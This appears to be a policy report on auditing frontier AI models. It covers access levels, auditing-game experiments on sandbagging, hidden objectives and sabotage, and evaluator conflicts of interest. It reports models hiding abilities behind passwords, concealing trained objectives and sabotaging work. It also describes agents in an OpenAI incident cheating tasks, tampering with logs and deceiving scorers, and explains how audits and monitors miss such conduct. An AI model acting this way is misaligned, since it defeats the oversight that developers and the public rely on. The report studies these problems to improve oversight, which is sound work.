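An auditor can fine-tune a model by training it further on a small set of examples the auditor supplies, then test the altered model. If a few examples greatly improve its performance, the model probably had the ability already, since so little training is unlikely to have taught it. According to Charnock and colleagues, fine-tuning therefore gives a more reliable upper limit on what a model can do than prompting does. This test is especially relevant if customers can fine-tune the model themselves.

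In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) compared what auditors could find with and without deeper access. Sandbagging means concealing ability during a test. A "red team" from the UK's AI Security Institute and its research partners prepared five models for the final game. Two performed worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The other three were benign, though two of these had distracting habits, such as switching languages.

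A "blue team" of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on a few correct examples. The table gives the probability they assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

| Model | What it was | Without training access | With training access |
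|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", one of the two sandbagging models.

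Training access helped evaluators identify Cedar as a sandbagging model, because its scores rose too sharply after a single correct demonstration for it to have plausibly learned the skill from that example. One demonstration from the relevant test restored full performance in both sandbagging models. But training sometimes improved benign models as well, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. Fine-tuning is therefore better evidence of what a model can do than of whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it to remove possible sandbagging before they measure dangerous abilities.

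The blue team also did not have time to train Yew, or to train Oak on the hacking test where it underperformed. Later analysis suggested that this training would probably have cleared Yew and caught Oak. This supports the decision of Charnock and colleagues to treat time as a separate part of access, since the team had permission to use a technique that worked but not enough time to apply it everywhere.

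The study had only one blue team, so it offers no statistical guarantees. The red team also built the sandbagging in directly. Models that sandbag without being designed to might be harder to expose through training, or easier to catch because they write down their reasoning.

With full access to the weights, an auditor can use every technique described so far, fine-tune the model towards any objective and alter its activations while it runs. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model by January 2026. The evidence for its value therefore comes mostly from open models and developers' own experiments.

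### Training data, code and internal records

An auditor with access to the training data can search it for a subject or phrase and read the matching documents. The search shows what the model may have learned, and so what to test. It can also reveal that test questions appeared in the training data, in which case the model may have memorised the answers. The data alone cannot show what the finished model does, but it can help explain behaviour the auditor has already observed.

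Source code and deployment settings show how the developer built the product around the model. They can show whether a refusal came from the model or a filter, which an auditor often cannot tell from outputs. They also show the scaffolding, which is the software that gives a model its tools and manages long tasks. Better scaffolding can greatly improve the same model's performance, so a test with poor scaffolding may underestimate what a customer could achieve.

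Evaluators can use internal records, such as test reports, transcripts and incident logs, to reconstruct what the company tested, what it found and what it did next. The weights of OpenAI's models, for example, would not have revealed the decision to let the evaluation continue before the Hugging Face intrusion.

Developers can disclose their internal results in more or less detail. At the low end, according to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. This took little effort and exposed no sensitive material, but METR had to trust the company. A full report would let an evaluator check the sample sizes, the methods, and whether the company had run its tests only with safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got past them.

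Records have gaps because employees do not write everything down and may write cautiously if they expect an outsider to read it. Interviews can fill some of these gaps. An evaluator can ask several teams about the same event and compare their answers. At OpenAI, this might have shown that some leaders did not know about the agents' message board. But a company can choose who speaks to the evaluator, and employees may hesitate to criticise their employer. Interviews are therefore most useful when the evaluator can check the answers against logs from the time.

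### The search for a planted objective

Researchers can test auditors by giving them a model with a known flaw and seeing whether they find it, an exercise called an auditing game. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to please reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

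*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective that the model had been trained to hide, which shows that skilled people can uncover such objectives. Some of the work used sparse autoencoders, and teams recognised the objective partly from the features that became active. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders as one of several techniques that the teams used.

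A test with four teams gives only a rough estimate of how often evaluators succeed. If every team had the same chance of success, three successes in four would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. A comparison between kinds of access would be even weaker evidence. For example, three of four teams with full access might succeed, compared with one of four teams that can only send queries. If access made no difference, a gap at least that large in favour of the first group would still occur by chance about 24% of the time.

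The game also had no benign models, so it could not show how often auditors would wrongly report a hidden objective. False positives were the blue team's most common mistake in the sandbagging game.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, explains why such exercises are hard to scale up. People cannot play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. They also vary in skill, and there are too few experts to fill enough teams. Anthropic therefore gave the same game to AI agents, which can replay it any number of times without remembering the answer.

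The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent working under realistic conditions found the objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, so Anthropic ran many at once and had another process combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. In one run, an interpretability tool led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing the model.

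Interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were key to winning the game, which supports giving evaluators deeper access for this kind of question. But Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, so the success rates may not carry over to other models. Agents also lost track of long investigations in ways that people would not, so they are imperfect substitutes for human auditors.

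### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

In AuditBench, a much larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests. Direct questioning did not readily reveal these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, which gave 896 attempts per set. An attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

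| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, meaning they need no view of the model's internals. In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering a message. Sampling user messages makes it write what a user might say next, and prefilling forces it to begin its answer with words the auditor has chosen. In the automated versions, a second model wrote many varied prompts for the technique. An ordinary chat window does not offer these methods, so auditors could gain a good deal from a more flexible query interface without a higher level of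 access.

White-box tools did worse than these on average. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five white-box tools together raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Steering, which adds a set of numbers to the activations to push the model towards honesty, was harmful overall. Steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed the false leads.

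In some cases a white-box tool made a large difference. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific legislation. An agent with only chat access identified this in one of 16 attempts, and an agent with a sparse autoencoder did so in eight. Automated prefilling succeeded in 15.

These results qualify Anthropic's finding about interpretability but do not bear on its finding about training data, since none of the 13 sets included a search of the data. Part of the failure was due to the agent, which ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models and often had useful evidence but could not turn it into the right hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the way researchers package a tool to matter less as agents improve. Their main results come from variants of one base model. The large number of attempts makes the figures precise for those variants but does not show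 that other models would behave the same way.

### How far to rely on interpretability

Most evidence in favour of interpretability tools comes from models that researchers have deliberately altered (model organisms). Narrow training can leave unusually clear traces, which makes a planted flaw easier to find than one that arose naturally. Szablewski and colleagues trained the same behaviours into models by different methods. For most combinations of behaviour and tool, some versions were substantially easier to interpret than others, and the tools succeeded much less often than earlier work suggested. No training method consistently produced models that were easier to interpret across behaviours, tools and model designs.

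Some altered models are also damaged. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes two that showed their planted behaviour at the same rate, 71%. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. A tool that works on the second may be detecting the damage rather than the planted behaviour.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by studying odd behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, an open model from Google misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The parameter names "max" and "min" had evidently misled it, because the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts after an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

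The researchers then asked AI predictors whether particular edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some predictors saw only the transcript. Others could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations). All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions here. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and it did not change after a night of automated attempts to tune each tool.

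The tools influenced the predictions, but they misled about as often as they helped. They usually showed that a concept was present in the model and rarely that it had caused anything. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The test covered only predictions about prompt edits, and it barred tools from altering the model's activations because that would come close to running the experiment. Auditors may use interpretability tools for other purposes, such as deciding where to look first. Still, editing the prompt and measuring again cost only about one or two dollars per investigation, and it needs only black-box access. Repeated edits give good evidence that a feature of the prompt caused an answer, but not of how the model processed the prompt.

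*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, is more optimistic. It argues that a model should find it difficult to hide deception from a sufficiently capable agent with diverse tools. AuditBench did not test this, because its agents got one additional tool at a time. This forecast may prove right as agents improve, but audits have to rely on methods that work now.

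An auditor also has to persuade other people. The rules of the sandbagging game required evidence that a referee could follow, and a regulator or court would require the same. The blue team's probes correctly pointed to one of the two sandbaggers across many tests, and relying on them would have improved the team's predictions somewhat. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the team could not tell which warnings to believe. For now, it is safest for auditors to treat a reading from inside a model as a lead and confirm it by other means, as the agent did with the bottled water.

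### When outputs are enough

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's usual pre-release audit would catch a model working against the company. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to classify them.

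The researcher got all five right and gave each of the three saboteurs more than a 97% chance of being one. Guessing at random would produce a perfect result about 3% of the time. The automated agent alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs, because its summary lost the most incriminating transcripts among thousands of others. The researcher found those transcripts by reading the ones with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

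The audit relied on the models' outputs, sometimes including their written reasoning, and used no interpretability tools. But nobody had trained these models to conceal what they were doing, which probably explains much of the difference from the sandbagging game. In a real audit, nobody knows in advance whether the model is hiding something, so a clean result from behavioural testing is good evidence against open misconduct but weak evidence against hidden misconduct.

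The researcher also had an advantage that outside testers usually lack, because he worked for Anthropic and did the same job in its real audits. The models sabotaged Anthropic's own work far more than unrelated tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues say that telling the models apart without relevant test material should be difficult. An outsider with the same query access would have needed the company to explain how its staff used the model. For this claim, additional information about the model would have helped more than access to its weights.

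### Which claims need which access

The access that an audit needs depends on the claim that it checks.

| Claim | Access that can support it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A product treats two groups alike | Queries; output probabilities make the test cheaper | The test inputs may not resemble real use |
| A model can produce a certain harmful answer | Queries; gradients speed up the search | One example does not show how common the failure is |
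| A model lacks a dangerous ability | Fine-tuning, good scaffolding and enough time, on a version without safeguards | A better method may still bring the ability out |
| A model has no hidden objective | Behavioural tests, training data and internal tools together | No combination has proved reliable |
| A company reported its tests accurately | Full internal reports and transcripts, plus some independent tests | The company may leave out unfavourable runs |
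| A company responded properly to a warning | Incident records and interviews | Records may be incomplete and staff guarded |

The last two claims require no access to the model's internals, so a developer could keep its weights private and still be open about its decisions.

For claims about the model, the experiments give more support to Access Level 2 than to Access Level 3. Fine-tuning exposed a sandbagger that 160 hours of other work had missed, and Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer it without significant security risk. Techniques that depend on activations have produced mixed results, although most tests used small or deliberately altered models. The weights could still be useful to evaluators, since better tools may come, and evaluators will have difficulty developing them for frontier models they are never allowed to examine.

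Deeper access should matter most for the claim that a model has no hidden objective, which is also the least settled claim. Tlaie and Farrell are right that queries alone cannot establish this, but the available alternatives cannot either. An auditor with every kind of access could responsibly report which searches the team ran, how often those searches had found planted flaws in similar models, and that they found nothing this time.

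## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An auditor with full access to a model can still produce a misleading report if it depends on the company it is auditing. In most evaluations of unreleased frontier models, the developer chooses the evaluator, sometimes pays it, decides what it may see, and can decline to invite it back. Accountants and pollution inspectors have worked on similar terms for decades, so their fields offer better evidence than AI does about how these terms affect findings.

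### How the conflict arises

The choice of evaluator can bias the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten evaluators differ only in strictness, and three of them would fail a particular model. If someone picks an evaluator at random, the model has a 30% chance of failing, but a developer that knows the evaluators' past work can avoid all three.

Payment adds a reason to soften findings. Suppose that an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer, which renews the contract each year with probability r. The expected number of further contracts is

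r / (1 − r)

The evaluator can expect nine more contracts if favourable reports keep r at 90%, but only one if a critical report lowers r to 50%. The critical report therefore costs it eight contracts, or $16 million. If exposure of a lenient report would cost the evaluator $40 million in other business, leniency pays only when the chance of exposure is below 40%. That chance is probably low in AI, because few outsiders can repeat a test on an unreleased model.

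Few evaluators would make this calculation openly. The pressure is more likely to affect small decisions, such as whether to include a doubtful result in the summary.

Evaluators who refuse payment still face pressure, because they need the developer's permission to study an unreleased model. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost" (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams under the arrangements it announced in November 2026.

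### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The American energy company Enron hid debts and losses from investors until it collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services, and in 2000 earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

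Enron's fees made up less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. The firm could have survived without them, but the partners in Houston who handled the account had much more to lose. An evaluator's size is therefore a poor guarantee of its independence.

In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its board, though the company still pays the auditor. The same law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors' work.

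A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how often auditors soften their findings and whether different terms would make them more honest, neither of which a single scandal can show.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor who measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a reformed audit system and left the rest under the usual one.

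| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed fee |
| Re-checks | None that affected the auditor | Independent staff repeated a sample of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, higher pay for readings that matched the re-checks |

The researchers also had independent staff take measurements at plants under the usual system to check the auditors' reports. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), while the independent staff found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, a pattern that honest measurement would be unlikely to produce.

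Auditors under the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully at the plants in the reformed group, which suggests that the terms of the work mattered more than the honesty of the individuals.

Plants in the reformed group also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the plants that had polluted most made the largest cuts. The average effect is modest, but the reform changed only the auditors' terms, not the pollution limits. The plants presumably responded because the regulator could now identify and punish the worst offenders. In Bovens's terms, the reform gave an existing forum, the regulator, accurate information.

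The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A developer that paid into a central fund but still chose its own evaluator would copy only part of the design. Pollution is also easier to audit than a general-purpose model. A second inspector can measure the same chimney a few days later against a limit set in law, whereas an AI evaluation may depend on the evaluator's judgement and on a version of the model that the developer has since replaced. The plants also had a legal duty to be audited, which few AI developers have.

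### METR's donors and its need for access

METR tries to avoid financial dependence on developers by refusing their money, including compensation for its risk assessments. Donations pay for most of its work, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. METR says it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute.

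In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). Commitments may cover several years, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but donations can evidently support a much larger evaluator than they could in 2024. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has explained that it has to compete with frontier developers for the people it needs.

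METR still receives free use of the companies' models. It disclosed that this benefit, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship" with AI companies. It also disclosed that it works in a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the evaluation in question had close personal relationships with such staff.

METR relies heavily on the companies' cooperation. It carried out 19 of the 22 risk assessments on its list of featured research in partnership with a developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which had published the weights.

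The report on the Hugging Face intrusion gives rare direct evidence of how this dependence can affect an evaluator's work. OpenAI did not pay METR for the investigation. METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that they stood by their findings and that, apart from confidential material OpenAI redacted, its feedback had not led them to remove anything important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting and editing. Outsiders cannot tell how much difference this made. The two organisations deserve credit for admitting it, and an evaluator that also depended on fees would have had more reason to keep quiet.

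An evaluator's donors can also lead people to doubt its independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Both statements could be accurate, since someone can invest in a company without working for it.

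Epoch AI, by contrast, takes money from large AI companies such as Google, though grants and donations provide most of its funding. When it released FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, in late 2024, it did not make clear that OpenAI had paid for the work. It acknowledged this in December, around the time that OpenAI announced a record score on the test. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, though Epoch said that the company had agreed not to train on them. The score may have been sound, but Epoch later accepted that it should have been more open.

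### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside party that works inside the developer's offices and systems. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. AFP reported that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years.

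The two companies already had a commercial partnership. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large companies adopt its model Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. A finding that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. NPR reported that the press releases about the evaluation did not mention this possible conflict.

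On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest and to keep full editorial control. At a minimum, they wrote, an organisation that embeds evaluators should not

- be owned or governed by a frontier AI company
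- have other significant commercial business with one
- accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out. The letter does not rule out a fixed fee from the developer, so Anthropic's direct payment would be acceptable if it did not depend on the results.

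In October, Anthropic published its own criteria in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This test is weaker than the letter's because a consulting firm as large as Accenture can do a great deal of business with Anthropic without depending on it, much as Andersen did with Enron.

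There are reasons not to dismiss the arrangement. Anthropic cited urgency as its reason for paying Accenture directly, and said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It is also giving METR employee-like access and working with SecureBio, so Accenture will not be its only outside evaluator. If the evaluators disagree and can say so, a lenient report will be easier to notice. No evidence has emerged that Accenture has softened a finding, but the work is too recent for that to mean much.

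Evaluators that sell other services to developers face the same problem. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 post for the ICLR machine-learning conference, discusses companies that supply data to AI developers and also rank their models on private tests. Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training on them but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the ranking favours a client.

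### What each remedy changes

The proposed remedies differ in which of the developer's powers they take away.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Evaluator funded by donations | Developer | Donors | Developer |
| Pooled fund | Fund | Fund, mostly with developers' money | Developer |
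| Assignment by a third body | The body | Depends on the scheme | Developer |
| Cooling-off periods, disclosure, accreditation or inspection of auditors | Developer | Developer | Developer |

**Pooled funds.** Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, an amount they compare to the average audit fees of large American companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, rotate evaluators after a set period, and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

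This would remove the fear of losing a particular client's fees, but the evaluators might still avoid offending the industry as a whole, because all the money would come from it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, provide the first money, so the rules on who controls the fund would matter a great deal. Companies could also refuse to contribute or pay less than the work requires. The largest contribution, $50 million a year, would be a quarter of the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to put into the effort with Accenture.

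A regulator or non-profit could choose the evaluator for each audit, either at random or by rota. This would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator and, if the regulator or non-profit also decided on renewal, from punishing a strict one. Gujarat could assign auditors at random because many of them could do the same job. AI evaluators are more specialised, and an expert in biological risk may know little about agents that attack computer systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia or subcontract work when none has all the necessary expertise. The regulator or non-profit could then assign a lead evaluator and let it choose the specialists.

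Developers would probably resist, because they worry about evaluators taking trade secrets to competitors. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect the secrets but leave each evaluator with fewer alternatives if the company dropped it.

An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to please it. Someone who has just left a developer may still hold its shares or may be judging a system they helped build. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a cooling-off period for moves in either direction. This reduces the influence of past and future jobs, but not that of current fees. It also makes recruitment harder, since people have to give up potential employers to become evaluators.

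Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships, and evaluators who adopt the AEF-1 standard already answer questions about conflicts of interest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement with OpenAI that lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Disclosure takes little effort and requires no new institution. It lets expert readers discount a report, but it doesn't show them by how much, and it doesn't remove the conflict.

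**Accreditation.** Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with tiers of certification and endorsements for specialities. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, wants the government to license verification organisations because evaluators that depend on large developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff", as he told CNBC. Some legislatures have begun to act on similar ideas. Accreditation can exclude incompetent and fraudulent evaluators, and the threat of losing a licence gives the others a reason to risk displeasing a client. But developers can still choose the most lenient accredited evaluator, and a licence does not guarantee rigorous work, as the case of Andersen, a licensed accounting firm, shows.

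A licence means little unless an "auditor of auditors" checks the holder's work. Brundage and colleagues propose a PCAOB-style non-profit that could revoke accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. Several contributors to their paper work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which the body would oversee. Its work would resemble the re-checks in Gujarat. In the earlier example, leniency stopped being profitable once the chance of exposure rose above 40%, and regular inspections could raise it that far without changing who pays the evaluator.

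The PCAOB's record is mixed. Its staff estimated that 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023 had serious gaps in evidence. Inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits, so the figure overstates how common such gaps are, but it shows that inspection finds faults without preventing them all. The overseer's employees can also have conflicts of interest. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB who passed on confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. In 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million over this and over cheating in staff training exams. A similar overseer for AI would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as developers and evaluators.

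None of these remedies takes control of access away from the developer. Doing so requires a law, or a contract that the developer cannot easily leave.

### Whether the field is too small for strict separation

Freedman told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. According to a 2026 Fortune article that supports independent verification, most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies building the models. A rule barring evaluators with any past or present connection to a developer might exclude many of the people best able to find a serious fault.

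Suppose an expert evaluator with ties to the developer finds 80% of serious faults and reports three-quarters of those, revealing 60% overall. A less skilled evaluator with no ties finds 30% and reports them all. The first is more useful, despite its conflict of interest. But if it reported only one in eight of the faults it found, as the auditors in Gujarat did, it would reveal 10%. The objection therefore depends on how much evaluators hold back, which nobody has measured for AI.

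The shortage may also ease. According to CNBC, the evaluation company Vals AI has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million. The Fortune article argues that a legal requirement for independent verification would create a market and draw engineers and auditors into the field. Anka Reuel told NPR that academics and government agencies could also take on some of the work.

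Outside scrutiny has drawbacks even when the evaluators are independent. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, noted in its report on AI accountability that pressure to open up to outsiders can make a company's self-examination less rigorous. It still concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough and that independence is fundamental to auditing in other fields.

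A workable rule could ban some ties and manage others. Equity, payment that depends on the findings and large sales contracts give an evaluator a direct stake in the result, and banning them would exclude few of the specialist non-profits. Former jobs and friendships are harder to avoid in a small field, so evaluators could disclose them and assign the affected staff to other work. The open letter takes roughly this approach, banning a few financial ties and asking evaluators to disclose and mitigate other conflicts.

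Re-checks would also need relatively few people. A second evaluator could repeat, say, one in five of the first one's tests, chosen at random after the first had submitted its results. The developer would have to keep the tested version of the model available until the re-check was finished.

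## How evaluators work inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators rely on the developer for desks, laptops, logins and permission to ask questions. A contract sets what they may see, whom they may talk to and what they may publish. Until recently, evaluators mostly worked from outside on material the developer sent them, and those reviews had already raised many of the disputes that the newer contracts are meant to settle.

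### Reviews from outside

In October 2025, METR published a review of a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. Anthropic gave METR non-public evidence through existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark where this evidence had influenced its conclusions, so readers could tell which conclusions they had to take on trust. It also acknowledged that its methods would not have held up against a developer that tried to game the review.

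These terms did not stop METR from criticising the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR considered the results weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing, and partly because METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

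Anthropic had not asked for comments on any particular redactions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey results that it only summarised, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the details. A company doesn't need to redact evidence it left out when writing a document, so a right to comment on redactions covers only part of what readers are missing.

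METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and told it how staff used and monitored AI and how fast the work was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose before METR wrote the public report. METR assessed companies instead of individual models and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of product releases. That would help with internal models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. The approval requirement still limited what the public could learn, and a reader who finds little about one company may not know whether there was little to report or the company had refused to allow disclosure.

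### Six days at OpenAI

After the intrusion, OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research work on its premises. They expected to spend two days there. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, they worked there for six days over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Had they stayed only two days, they would have had to base their conclusions on an incomplete record.

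If all three investigators worked eight hours on each of the six days, they had 144 hours to study about 1,200 agents, or roughly seven minutes per agent. That explains why they had AI agents do so much of the reading. In one case, an agent in the intrusion had submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the AI agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed, but they could not have checked every summary as carefully.

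In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out to understand how the models had behaved, a narrower question than how OpenAI had behaved. The report's stated scope was 26 June to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in his own summary that OpenAI defined the incident as the week of 7 to 13 July. Both periods leave out the first sighting of the message board in late May and the breach of OpenAI's own research cluster on 19 July.

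The investigators also could not query the research model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model's agents had written, but they could not rerun the model under changed conditions, which would have been the most direct way to find out why it acted as it did and how much further it might have gone.

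Despite having limited time and partial data, three people corrected OpenAI's first account of what the agents were trying to do. Greenblatt reported that the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours, and that they later spent days trying to deceive the scorer, including by attempting to tamper with logs.

METR had described a fuller investigation in July. According to The Decoder, it wanted outsiders to find out whether agents had deceived people, whether copies of a model had colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wanted them to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR thought this could take weeks or months, but that a shorter first investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner.

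The August report opens by stating that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to the conclusions. The terms were tighter that summer when one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI had the two researchers accompanied on site, and the devices it issued to them never left the premises. They gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

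There is good reason to keep the details of a monitoring system's weaknesses private, at least until the company has fixed them. Hiding that something was redacted is harder to justify, since an attacker learns little from it. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators more independence or access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to give them access similar to that of employees, and within days the company said that assessors should have "editorial independence". The White House accord later that month also called for independent evaluation but did not set out how it should work.

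Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one of the two people said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that the sources' description did not fit all of its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

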